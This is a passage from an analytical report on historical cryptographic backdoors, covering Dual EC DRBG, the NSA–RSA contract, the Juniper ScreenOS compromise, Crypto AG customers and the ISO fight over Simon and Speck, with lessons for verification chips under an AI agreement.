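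The strongest grounds for suspicion from this period come from an email exchange that became public in 2014. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees the standard names as authors, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the number that opens the backdoor. He added that Q could also be generated much as P was, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA later said that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

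Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood the significance of the reply. In his draft notes from the standards work, he asked for help with the mathematics from Johnson or "one of the NSA guys". So even the standard's co-author relied on the supplier to judge the supplier's design. A host state without its own specialists would be in a similar position with a verification chip.

### The Snowden documents and the RSA contract

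In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described the SIGINT Enabling Project, a $250 million-a-year programme that worked to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and to influence standards. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered Dual EC's weakness. It also reported that the agency had pushed the standard on the international standards body, ISO, and privately called this effort "a challenge in finesse".

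Records of the ISO process fit this account. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an ISO committee's draft standard on random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the entire draft and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same points that NIST later published. In 2005 ISO issued a standard that included Dual EC. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that, according to Snowden's documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard.

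These documents are good evidence that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards. They are less conclusive about Dual EC itself, because the newspapers did not publish the most important memos and the Times hedged its account with the word "appear".

In December, Menn (2013) reported in the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had a secret $10 million contract with RSA, an influential American security company. In return for the money, RSA made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own products. The report relied on two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the division that sold BSAFE had earned in the previous year, according to International Business Times' *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*.

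RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into BSAFE. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, during an industry-wide effort to develop stronger encryption. The denial does not rule out the payment, since RSA could have taken the money and believed the generator was sound. Channel Futures reports that dozens of current and former employees blamed the company for agreeing to the deal but said NSA officials had misrepresented the agency's intentions.

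*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) quotes RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, as later saying that the company's market was increasingly limited to the US government and its suppliers, and that the choice let it meet certification requirements. But the standard's three other generators could also meet those requirements, and Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than them even with every known optimisation. RSA also kept it as the default for six years after the Microsoft talk. The money would explain RSA's decisions better than certification does, but it would show only that the NSA wanted Dual EC widely used, not why.

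After the Snowden reports, NIST quickly advised users to stop using the algorithm and acknowledged that nobody had described where the default points came from (NIST, 2013). In April 2014, it removed the algorithm from the draft of a revised standard and told users to move to one of the other three generators as quickly as possible (NIST, 2014). It published the final version in 2015. NIST has never said that the backdoor was real. It concedes in its account of the affair that new constants might have addressed the concern, but it removed the algorithm because the public no longer had confidence in it. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in January 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after researchers found the problem was "regrettable", but he did not say whether anyone had kept the secret number.

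### Attacks on real software

A backdoor that works in theory may fail in a product that reveals too little of the generator's output. In April 2014, Checkoway and colleagues published a demonstration that people who generated their own constants could exploit the backdoor in practice. Richard George, a former senior NSA official, still made the argument about limited output the next month. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and show that they could recover anything in real life, and that nobody had done it.

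Researchers tested software libraries for TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. When a browser connects to a server, the server sends some random values unencrypted and uses the same generator to make the secret for that connection. Someone who knows the secret key d can work out the generator's state from those values and compute the connection's secret. The researchers did not know the real d, so they chose their own, put a matching Q into each library, and recorded and decrypted the traffic. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

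| Library | What the attacker must guess | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 missing bits, in up to 30 positions | 0.04 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 missing bits | 63.96 |
| Microsoft SChannel, using an earlier connection | 32 missing bits | 62.97 |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | About 34 bits | 182.64 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), with only the clock unknown | 16 missing bits, then the time to the microsecond | 0.02 |
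| OpenSSL (repaired), with the clock and process number unknown | As above, plus a 15-bit process number | 83.32 |

The times vary so much because the libraries use random numbers differently. BSAFE for C saves leftover random bytes for the next request, so an eavesdropper always sees a complete 30-byte output. The Java version reveals only 28 bytes, which leaves the attacker another 16 bits to guess. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and a process number into the generator's state, and the attacker has to guess those too. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83-minute attack time.

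OpenSSL needed repair because a bug shut the generator down as soon as anyone switched Dual EC on. The version with this bug had passed US government certification. A certificate for a verification chip could be just as uninformative if the laboratory checks only selected functions under test conditions.

The same attack can also reveal a server's long-term signing key. Two common signature schemes, DSA and ECDSA, use a fresh random number k for each signature, and the signature satisfies

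S × k = H + a × R

modulo a known number. Here S and R are the two parts of the signature, H is computed from the message, and a is the private signing key. Outsiders know everything except k and a. If the generator that produced k was Dual EC, the holder of d can find k and then solve for a. A single signature is enough. A verification chip that signed its reports in this way would be open to forgery after its first report.

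The experiments don't show how many people were exposed. Checkoway and colleagues scanned the internet, and only 720 of the 21.8 million servers that replied could be identified as using BSAFE for Java. SChannel used Dual EC only if someone had set it as the system default. But the scan covered only web servers and could not detect every product that contained the algorithm. NIST's list of validated products included dozens of commercial libraries with Dual EC.

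### What is proven and what is inferred

The number d provably exists, and the experiments showed that anyone who has it can break real connections. We can only infer whether the NSA has it, because an honest designer could have picked a random number, computed Q from it and thrown the number away, and the resulting Q would look the same.

If someone leaked the secret key d, anyone could quickly confirm it by multiplying Q by d and checking that the result is P. But the NSA could never prove that it doesn't have d, because nobody can demonstrate that they have deleted every copy of a number. An honest American supplier that used unexplained constants in a verification chip would have the same difficulty.

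A change that NIST made to Dual EC in March 2007 adds to the suspicion. Users can mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, this often defeated the backdoor because it broke the link between an output and the next state. NIST's change added a step that restored the link, so an attacker needed only to guess the extra data. The official reason for the step was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have done this without restoring the backdoor. However, none of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues carried out depended on the new step.

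The other proposal was Extended Random, an addition to TLS that an NSA employee co-wrote in 2008 with Defense Department funding. It would have made each side send more random data unencrypted, cutting the attacker's work on a typical connection from about 2^31 operations to 2^15. The proposal's stated reason was that the existing random values were too short for high-security use, but Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that comes close to exploiting their length. The proposal never became part of the TLS standard. BSAFE for Java contained code for it, switched off in the version the researchers examined.

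George's innocent explanation was that the NSA wanted to use Dual EC in its own equipment and expected nobody else to choose it "because it looks ugly, it's really slow". This is hard to reconcile with a $10 million payment to make it the default in a commercial toolkit. The NSA's own use of the generator would not be reassuring either, because an asymmetric backdoor does not endanger its owner as long as d stays secret.

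*The strange story of "Extended Random"*, an essay by a cryptographer, warns that in such cases "you never really get absolute proof" and that investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences. There are many here, and they all suggest that the NSA kept d. It probably did, but d has never become public, and nobody has published an example of the agency using it to read a particular message.

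It would be reckless for a rival government to protect state secrets with a generator whose designer could have kept a master key, even if there were a fair chance that he hadn't.

### Constants that anyone can reproduce

Johnson's forbidden alternative would have removed most of the suspicion. Certicom's patent application describes a version in which the designer publishes an arbitrary string of text and runs it through a hash function, which turns it into a number nobody can control. This number becomes the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, which happens about half the time, the designer changes the string by a fixed rule and tries again. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same Q. A number d for which P = dQ still exists, but the designer can't find it any more easily than anyone else can.

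The procedure must generate both P and Q, unless P is already fixed. Otherwise a dishonest designer could generate Q openly, choose d = 7 and publish 7Q as P.

NIST's standard included instructions for generating new points verifiably. But as Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* recounts, it also advised users to keep the original points, and products that used others could not get government certification. Kelsey said in 2013 that as far as NIST knew, nobody had generated their own. Few companies would guard against a danger the standard didn't explain if doing so meant losing a certificate their customers required. The option to replace a supplier's constants in a verification chip would similarly be worth little if, for example, the inspecting state accepted reports only from chips with the original constants.

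A reproducible procedure still leaves the designer some freedom, because he chooses the string. If he secretly knows of a weakness that affects one set of constants in a million, he can try a few million harmless-looking strings and publish one that gives him a weak set. This trick would not have worked for the Dual EC backdoor. Even with a list of 2^60 points whose secret numbers he knew, and 2^60 attempts to hit one of them, his chance of success would be about 1 in 2^136. For other algorithms the risk may be real, and two rival governments could reduce it by each contributing a random string. Each would first publish a hash of its string, so that neither could change its string after seeing the other's, and they would then derive the constants from both.

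Shumow and Ferguson suggested two other remedies. One was to drop about half of each output instead of 16 bits. The attacker would then face about 2^128 possibilities, so even knowing d would not help. This is a better remedy than reproducible constants because nobody has to trust the constants at all. The other was to use a new random Q for each instance of the generator. This would remove the single master key, but a supplier that made each Q at the factory could keep a list of the matching secrets.

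Even with good constants, Dual EC would have been slow and, unless it dropped more bits, measurably biased. Nor would good constants in the published design assure a buyer that the product was safe, because a manufacturer or an intruder can put a different Q into it, as happened with Juniper's firewalls.

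## Juniper: what forensic analysis of the firewall code found

On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls controlled what traffic could enter a network and ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between two sites, such as a bank's head office and a branch. The code gave attackers a way to log in as an administrator and a separate way to decrypt VPN traffic. The US Defense Department and nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies were major customers, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021).

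Juniper released patches but declined to say more about the break-in. Checkoway had earlier run experimental attacks on Dual EC in web software. He and nine other researchers reconstructed much of the Juniper story in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018). They found that ScreenOS had used Dual EC since 2008, with Juniper's own point Q instead of the one the NSA supplied for the standard. In 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's Q with a different one.

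### Comparing the releases

The researchers worked from the firmware that Juniper shipped to customers, without the source code its programmers wrote. They used software to turn the firmware back into something like source code. This recovers what a program does but not the names programmers gave its parts, so the researchers had to work out what each part was for. They did this for dozens of releases covering nearly a decade.

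Researchers compared Juniper's patched releases with the ones before and found only two differences in the VPN code. One was the 32-byte x-coordinate of Q. The other was the stored answer to a self-test, in which the firewall runs its generator from a fixed starting value and checks the result. A new Q changes the result, so the intruder had also replaced the stored answer, which kept the firewall passing the test.

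Older releases revealed much bigger changes in 2008, which Juniper's own engineers made, as far as the researchers know.

| Release | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenOS 6.2 | October 2008 | Juniper adds Dual EC with its own Q and rewrites the code around it |
| ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 | August 2012 | First 6.3 release with the intruder's Q |
| ScreenOS 6.2.0r15 | September 2012 | First 6.2 release with the intruder's Q |
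| ScreenOS 6.3.0r17 | April 2013 | First release with the hard-coded password |
| Patched releases | December 2015 | Juniper restores its own Q |

The password has no apparent connection to the change to Q. Anyone who knew it could log in to an affected firewall remotely with full control. According to Bloomberg, the intruders disguised it as debugging code. Logging in with the password left a small record, although Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete it. Decrypting VPN traffic left no record on the firewall.

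### The safeguard that never ran

In October 2013, soon after the Snowden reports on Dual EC, Juniper published an article assuring customers that ScreenOS was not vulnerable. Juniper said that ScreenOS used its own points instead of the standard's and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. The second generator should have defeated even an attacker who knew the secret number d for the firewall's Q, because it would have hidden the raw Dual EC output.

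But the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Each time ScreenOS needed random numbers, Dual EC first filled a 32-byte block of memory, and the firewall took a new key and starting value for X9.31 from it. X9.31 was then supposed to overwrite the block eight bytes at a time, until a counter of the bytes replaced reached 32. However, the step that prepared X9.31 used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped the overwriting and returned the block with the raw Dual EC output still inside.

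The previous version, 6.1, kept the counter private to the routine that used it, so no other step could alter it. It also gave X9.31 a new key only once every 10,000 requests, while version 6.2 did so on every request. If Juniper had kept the old interval, the shared counter would have exposed raw output on only one request in 10,000.

The mistake was hard to see. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine but missed it until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted the counter. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS to US government standards as a product that used X9.31, without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

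Juniper's other assurance was also false by the time the company gave it in October 2013, because the firewalls it was then shipping contained the intruder's Q instead of Juniper's own.

### From one visible number to the VPN's key

When two devices set up a VPN connection, they exchange unencrypted random numbers called nonces, which make the session different from every earlier one. In version 6.1 the nonces were 20 bytes long, as they are on most devices that use the same protocol. An eavesdropper who saw 20 bytes of a 32-byte x-coordinate would have to guess the other 96 bits, which is infeasible. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonce to 32 bytes, 30 of which came from a single x-coordinate, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 16 bits.

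The devices then agree on a key using a method called Diffie-Hellman. Suppose they work modulo 17, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17, and start from the number 3. The firewall picks a secret number, 6, computes 3^6 = 729, and sends the remainder, 15. The other device picks 7, computes 3^7 = 2,187, and sends the remainder, 11. The firewall then computes 11^6 and the other device computes 15^7. Both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key.

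An eavesdropper sees the 15 and the 11, but with numbers of realistic size he can't work out either secret from them. However, the firewall gets its secret number from the same generator as its nonce. As in the attacks on TLS, an eavesdropper who knows d can therefore work out the 6 from the nonce. He then computes 11^6 and gets 8, just as the firewall did. This is passive decryption, because he only has to record the traffic, not interfere with it.

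The eavesdropper can run Dual EC forward but not backward, so a nonce does not help him work out a secret number that the firewall generated earlier. The main ScreenOS code appears to generate each connection's secret before its nonce, which would protect a connection if it were the only one he had recorded. But version 6.2 also began generating nonces in advance, to save time. At start-up, a typical firewall might use the generator's first four outputs for nonces and the next two for secrets. The first connection would then use output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret, so the eavesdropper could use the nonce to predict the secret. Without this change, he could still have recorded several connections and used the nonce from one to predict the secret for a later one.

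To check this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and put their own Q into its firmware. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted one of each, using only that connection's recorded traffic. Some customers would have been safer because the older version of the protocol let two devices also mix a password into the key. A strong password kept the connection secure even against someone who knew d. The newer version did not give this protection.

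### Mistake or design?

In version 6.2, Juniper added Dual EC, disabled the safeguard, refreshed X9.31 on every request and lengthened the nonce. Together these changes look suspicious, because an attacker who knew d needed all four. The researchers know of no cryptographic advantage in a nonce longer than 20 bytes.

Each change also has a possible innocent explanation. The counter probably stood at 32 because the preparation step had just used up all 32 bytes of the block, and reusing a counter is an ordinary programming mistake. Once the generator produced 32 bytes at a time, a programmer may have just sent all of them. Preparing numbers in advance makes connections faster. The code can't show whether the changes were deliberate, because a deliberate error and an honest one compile to the same instructions. The researchers say the answer might be found in Juniper's revision records, bug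 reports and internal emails, or in the engineers' memories.

Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had the matching d. According to an October 2020 Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, the company told Congress it had never investigated why it installed Dual EC. Juniper also says nobody involved in that decision still works there, according to SecurityWeek.

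### Who asked for Dual EC, and who changed it

In July 2020, Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress that it relied heavily on NIST standards and had followed its usual practice in adopting Dual EC. But it also told Congress that it had added the algorithm "at the request of a customer", according to the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, and would not confirm whether the customer was a US agency. Reuters saw a 2016 message in which Juniper told a security researcher much the same.

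In September 2021 Bloomberg reported that the customer was the Defense Department, the NSA's parent agency. According to its report, the department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and Juniper agreed although its engineers knew of the suspected backdoor. Bloomberg's sources were four unnamed people, a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who had either taken part in the decision or heard about it in briefings. The department declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper. The account fits Juniper's own admission about a customer, so it is probably right about who asked. It does not show that the department asked for the faulty counter or the longer nonce, or that it supplied Juniper's Q. In January 2021 Lynch, Wyden and other lawmakers had asked the NSA whether it had requested Dual EC or the different points, and Wyden told Bloomberg that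 the agency refused to answer.

The intruder's identity is less certain. OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA* records that press reports in the first weeks listed the NSA, a British or Israeli partner agency, Russia and China as possible culprits. In its 2020 letter, Juniper blamed "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the nation. Two unnamed people told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was China, but would not describe the evidence.

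Bloomberg went further and named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had read. According to these sources, hackers stole a copy of the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, and soon returned and changed Q on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the theft but took it for ordinary commercial espionage. China's foreign ministry called the United States a thief crying "catch the thief" and objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

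The internal document makes Bloomberg's account better evidence than the Reuters report, but the public can't read the document, and at least one detail in the account is wrong. Bloomberg says the hackers added the password in 2014, but the researchers found it in firmware released in April 2013. The mistake doesn't directly affect the attribution, but it shows the risk of relying on an account that passed through several people's memories. China was probably responsible, though Juniper has not confirmed it.

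An agency that already held the d for Juniper's original Q could have read the traffic without touching the code, and replacing Q would only have added a risk of discovery. The replacement is therefore mild evidence against the NSA as the intruder, whether or not the agency held d.

### Can another party take over a backdoor?

Critics of government backdoors use Juniper as their standard example of how access built for one party will sooner or later serve another. US officials have long hoped for access that only they can use, which the NSA calls NOBUS, for "nobody but us", and an asymmetric backdoor seems to provide it.

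The cryptographer Matthew Green, one of the ten researchers, explained the flaw in this reasoning in a thread that Muffett reproduces in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*. Green said that everyone had asked whether an outsider could get the secret key, but nobody had considered that an outsider could "rekey" the backdoor by changing 32 bytes. The intruder at Juniper did not need the original d, because he could install a new Q whose d he already knew.

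Somebody replaced Q, Juniper distributed the replacement in official releases for more than three years, and the researchers' experiment shows that whoever held the new d could decrypt traffic. It is not proven that the original Q gave anyone access. If Juniper chose it honestly and kept no d, nobody could have used it to decrypt traffic before the intruder replaced it. There is also no public evidence that the intruder read any traffic, and when Bloomberg reported in 2021, no victim other than Juniper had come to light. The intruder almost certainly kept the new d, though, since replacing Q would otherwise have achieved nothing except to shut out a rival.

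Juniper told Congress in a letter that Dual EC "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. This may well be true of the break-in to Juniper's network, which could have happened whatever algorithm the firewalls used. But Dual EC certainly made it easier to exploit Juniper's customers afterwards.

A better objection is that an intruder who can rewrite a firewall's code doesn't need an existing backdoor, because he can add one. The researchers answer that building this kind of access from scratch would have taken a series of invasive changes, each of which would have increased the risk of discovery. The password weakens their answer a little, because it was a crude backdoor added from scratch and it still survived for two years and eight months, until the same code review found both backdoors. Dual EC probably helped the intruder more through what it let him do than by hiding his work from Juniper's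 engineers. He could read traffic from a distance without logging in to anything, and no test of the generator's output could have revealed the backdoor.

The Juniper case shows that exclusive access to a backdoor depends on controlling who can change the product as well as who holds the key. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new access system for the authorities. The case does not show that no government can ever keep a backdoor to itself.

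### Update rights over a verification chip

Juniper's customers received the intruder's Q by installing official updates, as security experts advise. A verification chip would normally accept new firmware only with a valid digital signature, but that check would not have stopped the attack Bloomberg describes. The hackers altered the code before release, so the supplier would have signed their version without knowing it had been changed.

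The same weakness would affect a rule that several states must jointly approve each update to a chip like flexHEG. If Chinese and American officials both sign a file that one company has compiled, an intruder in that company's network can still fool both. To prevent this, each state would have to compile the firmware itself, from source code its experts have read, and confirm that it gets an identical file.

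Comparison with the previous release would have easily caught the 2012 change to Q, since a routine update had no reason to alter it. A verification chip will contain similar values, such as the public keys that determine whose firmware it accepts and who can read its reports. The parties could list these values when they certify the chip and reject any routine update that changes one. Comparison would have been far less useful in 2008, because Juniper's rewrite was an official upgrade that made many legitimate changes, and the decisive error was a shared counter. A chip update on that scale would need to be certified from scratch.

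Inspection is harder when a repair is urgent. In December 2015 Juniper told customers to install its patches "with the highest priority". A host state that spends two months inspecting such a patch leaves a publicly known hole open in the meantime, but installing it immediately means giving up the inspection. The patch may also fail to solve the problem. Juniper's first one restored the old Q and kept Dual EC, although the company already knew that attackers could exploit it, and Juniper agreed to remove the algorithm only after press coverage of the researchers' results. An agreement on AI would need to settle in advance whether a chip with a known flaw keeps reporting while the host inspects the repair, and how much weight to give its reports during that time.

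China has the more obvious reason to object if only an American company can update the chips in Chinese data centres, but the United States has reason to worry too. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Chinese hackers altered the code of an American security product from outside the company and went unnoticed for three years. The same kind of attack on a verification chip's supplier could make Chinese data centres under-report their training, and the false reports would carry a valid American signature.

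## What buyers and standards bodies did after disclosures

Some of Crypto AG's customers switched to other suppliers in the 1990s after learning that the company might have deceived them. Iran had more reason than most to leave, but it resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately after releasing the company's salesman from prison.

### Who left Crypto AG and who stayed

Customers doubted Crypto AG's machines long before the press did. After the Falklands War, Argentina summoned Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who was the company's scientific adviser and secretly worked for the CIA and the BND. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old voice scrambler, but that their main cipher machines were unbreakable. The lie was believable because it was half true; analogue scramblers of that kind were notoriously insecure. According to a Washington Post story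 reprinted in the Daily Herald, the CIA's history records that the Argentines "swallowed hard, but kept buying".

Chile complained as well, and Widman feared that its experts were close to breaking their own machines. They threatened to switch to Datotek, an American maker. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, which he could safely predict because the NSA would back him up. He also promised Chile a stronger cipher made exclusively for it, and Chile stayed. Egypt was harder to satisfy and eventually bought from Mils Elektronik in Austria, which the BND controlled at the time. (It is unclear whether the agencies could read Mils machines, since most of them used a method that is unbreakable when used properly.)

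Iran had been suspicious of its Crypto AG machines since 1986, when Reagan made remarks about Libyan messages, because it knew Libya used the company's machines too. Iranian officials questioned the salesman Hans Bühler at length that year but kept buying from the company. In March 1992 they arrested him during a routine trip to Tehran and held him for nine months. He came home in January 1993, after the BND secretly supplied the $1 million Iran demanded.

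The Post describes the arrest as Iran's belated response to its suspicions. But according to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, the Iranians accused Bühler of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, and never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably picked him at random, to trade for an Iranian the Swiss had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar. If so, the arrest is weak evidence of what Iran thought of its equipment, and Iran's quick return as a customer is less surprising. Both versions rely on the agencies' own papers, and neither includes anything from Iran.

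Bühler had known nothing about the company's owners, but he came back suspicious and began talking to journalists. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss and Austrian television with a disguised former head of research, and a book about his case came out at the same time. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, dismissed the claims on the same programme. He pointed out that the German and Swiss governments bought the company's machines and argued that they would hardly buy rigged ones. Viewers could not have known that the company made sound machines for some customers and weak ones for others.

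Crypto AG then sued Bühler, and in 1995 he settled. He agreed to declare that he had no grounds for his accusation and to pay 100,000 Swiss francs each time he spoke to the press. A foreign ministry reviewing its contract the next year would have found that the main accuser had withdrawn his accusation. But it could also have read a December 1995 Baltimore Sun report on the minutes of a 1975 meeting, which listed an NSA cryptographer among the people advising Crypto AG on its designs.

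At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. The Post doesn't say which left for good. Iran was not among those countries, and Der Spiegel (1996) still counted Iran, Iraq and Libya as customers of the company, although all three were high on the American agencies' target list.

### Why suspicion was not enough

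Leaving Crypto AG would have helped customers only if they switched to a maker that the agencies did not control. According to Crypto Museum, the agencies had influence over Philips, Siemens, Datotek and about a dozen others, and owned a second Swiss firm, Omnisec. The main exception was Gretag, also Swiss. By 1980 the NSA could read 96 per cent of the traffic it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, but only about 7 per cent from new Gretag machines. These are the agencies' own figures, but if they are roughly right, customers could have bought a much more secure machine. The agencies spread rumours about Gretag to deter them.

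Most customers could not have told rigged machines from secure ones by testing them. In the comments on Schneier's *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (2008), sixteen years after Bühler's arrest, one participant called the evidence against the company "very circumstantial". He thought it odd that anyone still had to rely on a settled court case and disgruntled employees when so many cryptographers outside government could examine a machine.

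A buyer who can't test a product may go by what other buyers do. Andreas Linde, the Swedish businessman who bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018, had heard the allegations but considered them "just rumors". He assumed that foreign governments had tested the machines thoroughly and would have left if they had found anything. Many of those governments may have assumed the same about one another, in which case a long customer list was very weak evidence that the machines were secure. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write that the customers the agencies inherited when they bought the company were a key part of the operation's success.

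Some governments, particularly in poorer countries, never got round to replacing their machines. Nigeria had left a large shipment in a warehouse, where a company representative found it two years later, still in its packaging. By contrast, Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own equipment, and Crypto AG lost most of its business there. Iraq did this before the Bühler affair, so the later disclosures can't explain it.

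Crypto AG survived until 2018, but by the mid-1990s it would have gone bankrupt without American money, so its survival makes its customers look more loyal than they were. Its decline isn't a good measure of the damage from the disclosures either, because it already made no profit in 1987, five years before Bühler's arrest. There was a recession, more governments were building their own machines, and encryption was moving from hardware into software.

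Swiss encryption as a whole kept its appeal. Swissinfo reports that a newspaper analysed export licences from 1997 to 2019 and found that countries turned to Swiss encryption at the first sign of trouble. About 2,600 of the 40,000 approved exports were for secure communications. These totals cover all Swiss exporters, so they don't show how many buyers stayed with Crypto AG.

### What proof changed in 2020

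The disclosures of February 2020 were far stronger than those of the 1990s, but they were a poor test of whether proof changes what buyers do, because the Swiss government restricted exports before buyers had much chance to decide. It had already suspended general export licences for encryption devices in December 2019, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3515/2020, B-4393/2020* (2020). In June 2020 it suspended individual applications from Linde's company, Crypto International, and from what remained of the old firm.

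Crypto International soon announced that it would dismiss 83 of its 85 employees. Its owners blamed the authorities' inaction, Swissinfo reports, and did not say that customers had left. Linde had claimed in February that the affair had brought in new customers, according to Zug4You (2020). He had an incentive to say so, and customers who were waiting for equipment may have had doubts by the summer. But the company could not have exported without a licence, even to a willing buyer.

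Sweden reportedly cancelled an official event with Switzerland that autumn. Swissinfo's *Crypto affair prompts tensions between Switzerland and Sweden*, citing unnamed sources, attributes the cancellation to anger over the licence suspension and its effect on a Swedish-owned firm, not to the spying. In December Swiss prosecutors dropped their case after concluding that Crypto AG had broken no law when it applied for its licences. According to Swissinfo's *Government calls for swift decision on Crypto export licences*, the government then told officials to approve the suspended applications if they met the usual requirements. By then Crypto International had lost almost all its employees.

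### Simon and Speck at ISO

ISO withdrew its endorsement of Dual EC after the Snowden reports. In October 2014 the Americans proposed that it standardise two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, and were designed for small, cheap devices such as sensors. Although their full specifications had been public since 2013, delegates worried that the NSA was promoting them because it knew of an attack that nobody else had found.

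The opposition came from American allies. When ISO first asked its members for comments, Germany and Norway objected, while the United States and Russia were in favour. Japan and Israel later joined the opponents. Menn (2017) interviewed a dozen current and former delegates for *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* and reported that their suspicion stemmed largely from the Snowden documents. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told him, "I don't trust the designers." Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

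The experts asked for a design rationale, a paper in which designers customarily explain their choices and list the attacks they have tried. The NSA's representatives first replied that providing one wasn't their job. They produced one in 2017, but it mostly cited other people's research.

The dispute over this paper centred on the ciphers' security margins. A block cipher repeats a simple set of operations, called a round, many times. Extra rounds make it slower but harder to break, and its security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack can't reach. The NSA claimed that the margins averaged about 30 per cent and were always above 25 per cent. It did not show its calculations, so ISO's experts tried to work out the margins from other figures in the paper.

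Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys has 68 rounds. According to the paper, the strongest single statistical pattern becomes too faint to use after 37 rounds. Many fainter patterns can reinforce one another, and the paper allowed up to 50 per cent more rounds for this, bringing the total to 55.5. An attacker can usually get past one more round at each end, which raises it to 57.5. That leaves a margin of 10.5 rounds out of 68, about 15 per cent, or half of what the NSA claimed.

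When the experts pointed this out, the NSA changed its assumption from 50 per cent to 25, saying the first figure had been very cautious. That gives a margin of 29 per cent. The agency said that published work and its own internal analysis supported the new assumption, but it did not release the analysis. For Speck, the experts calculated that no version had a margin above about 18 per cent. A thin margin is not a backdoor, and none of these calculations broke either cipher, but outsiders could not reproduce the reassuring figure the designers had originally given.

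The NSA's handling of the process made things worse. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the project's editors, so they decided how to respond to objections to their own work. At a 2015 meeting in Jaipur, an NSA expert who had also worked on standardising Dual EC reportedly called it the elephant in the room and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. Experts later asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics had since published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. When Menn asked the agency whether it could break the ciphers, officials said only that they firmly believed the ciphers were secure.

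Much of the public detail about these closed meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, and the official minutes omit the exchange about Dual EC. The ballots are better evidence. A draft needed support from about two-thirds of the countries that voted for or against it.

| National ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
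| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| December 2017 to February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The NSA had already withdrawn the versions with 48-bit blocks, and in 2017, between the first and second ballots, it dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. This concession persuaded just enough countries for the second ballot to pass, but ISO's rules also call for serious objections to be resolved, so the committee held a third. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

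More countries supported Simon and Speck than opposed them in every ballot. However, many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher and abstain or approve by default (26 abstained in the first ballot). The ciphers failed because a minority with that expertise could block them.

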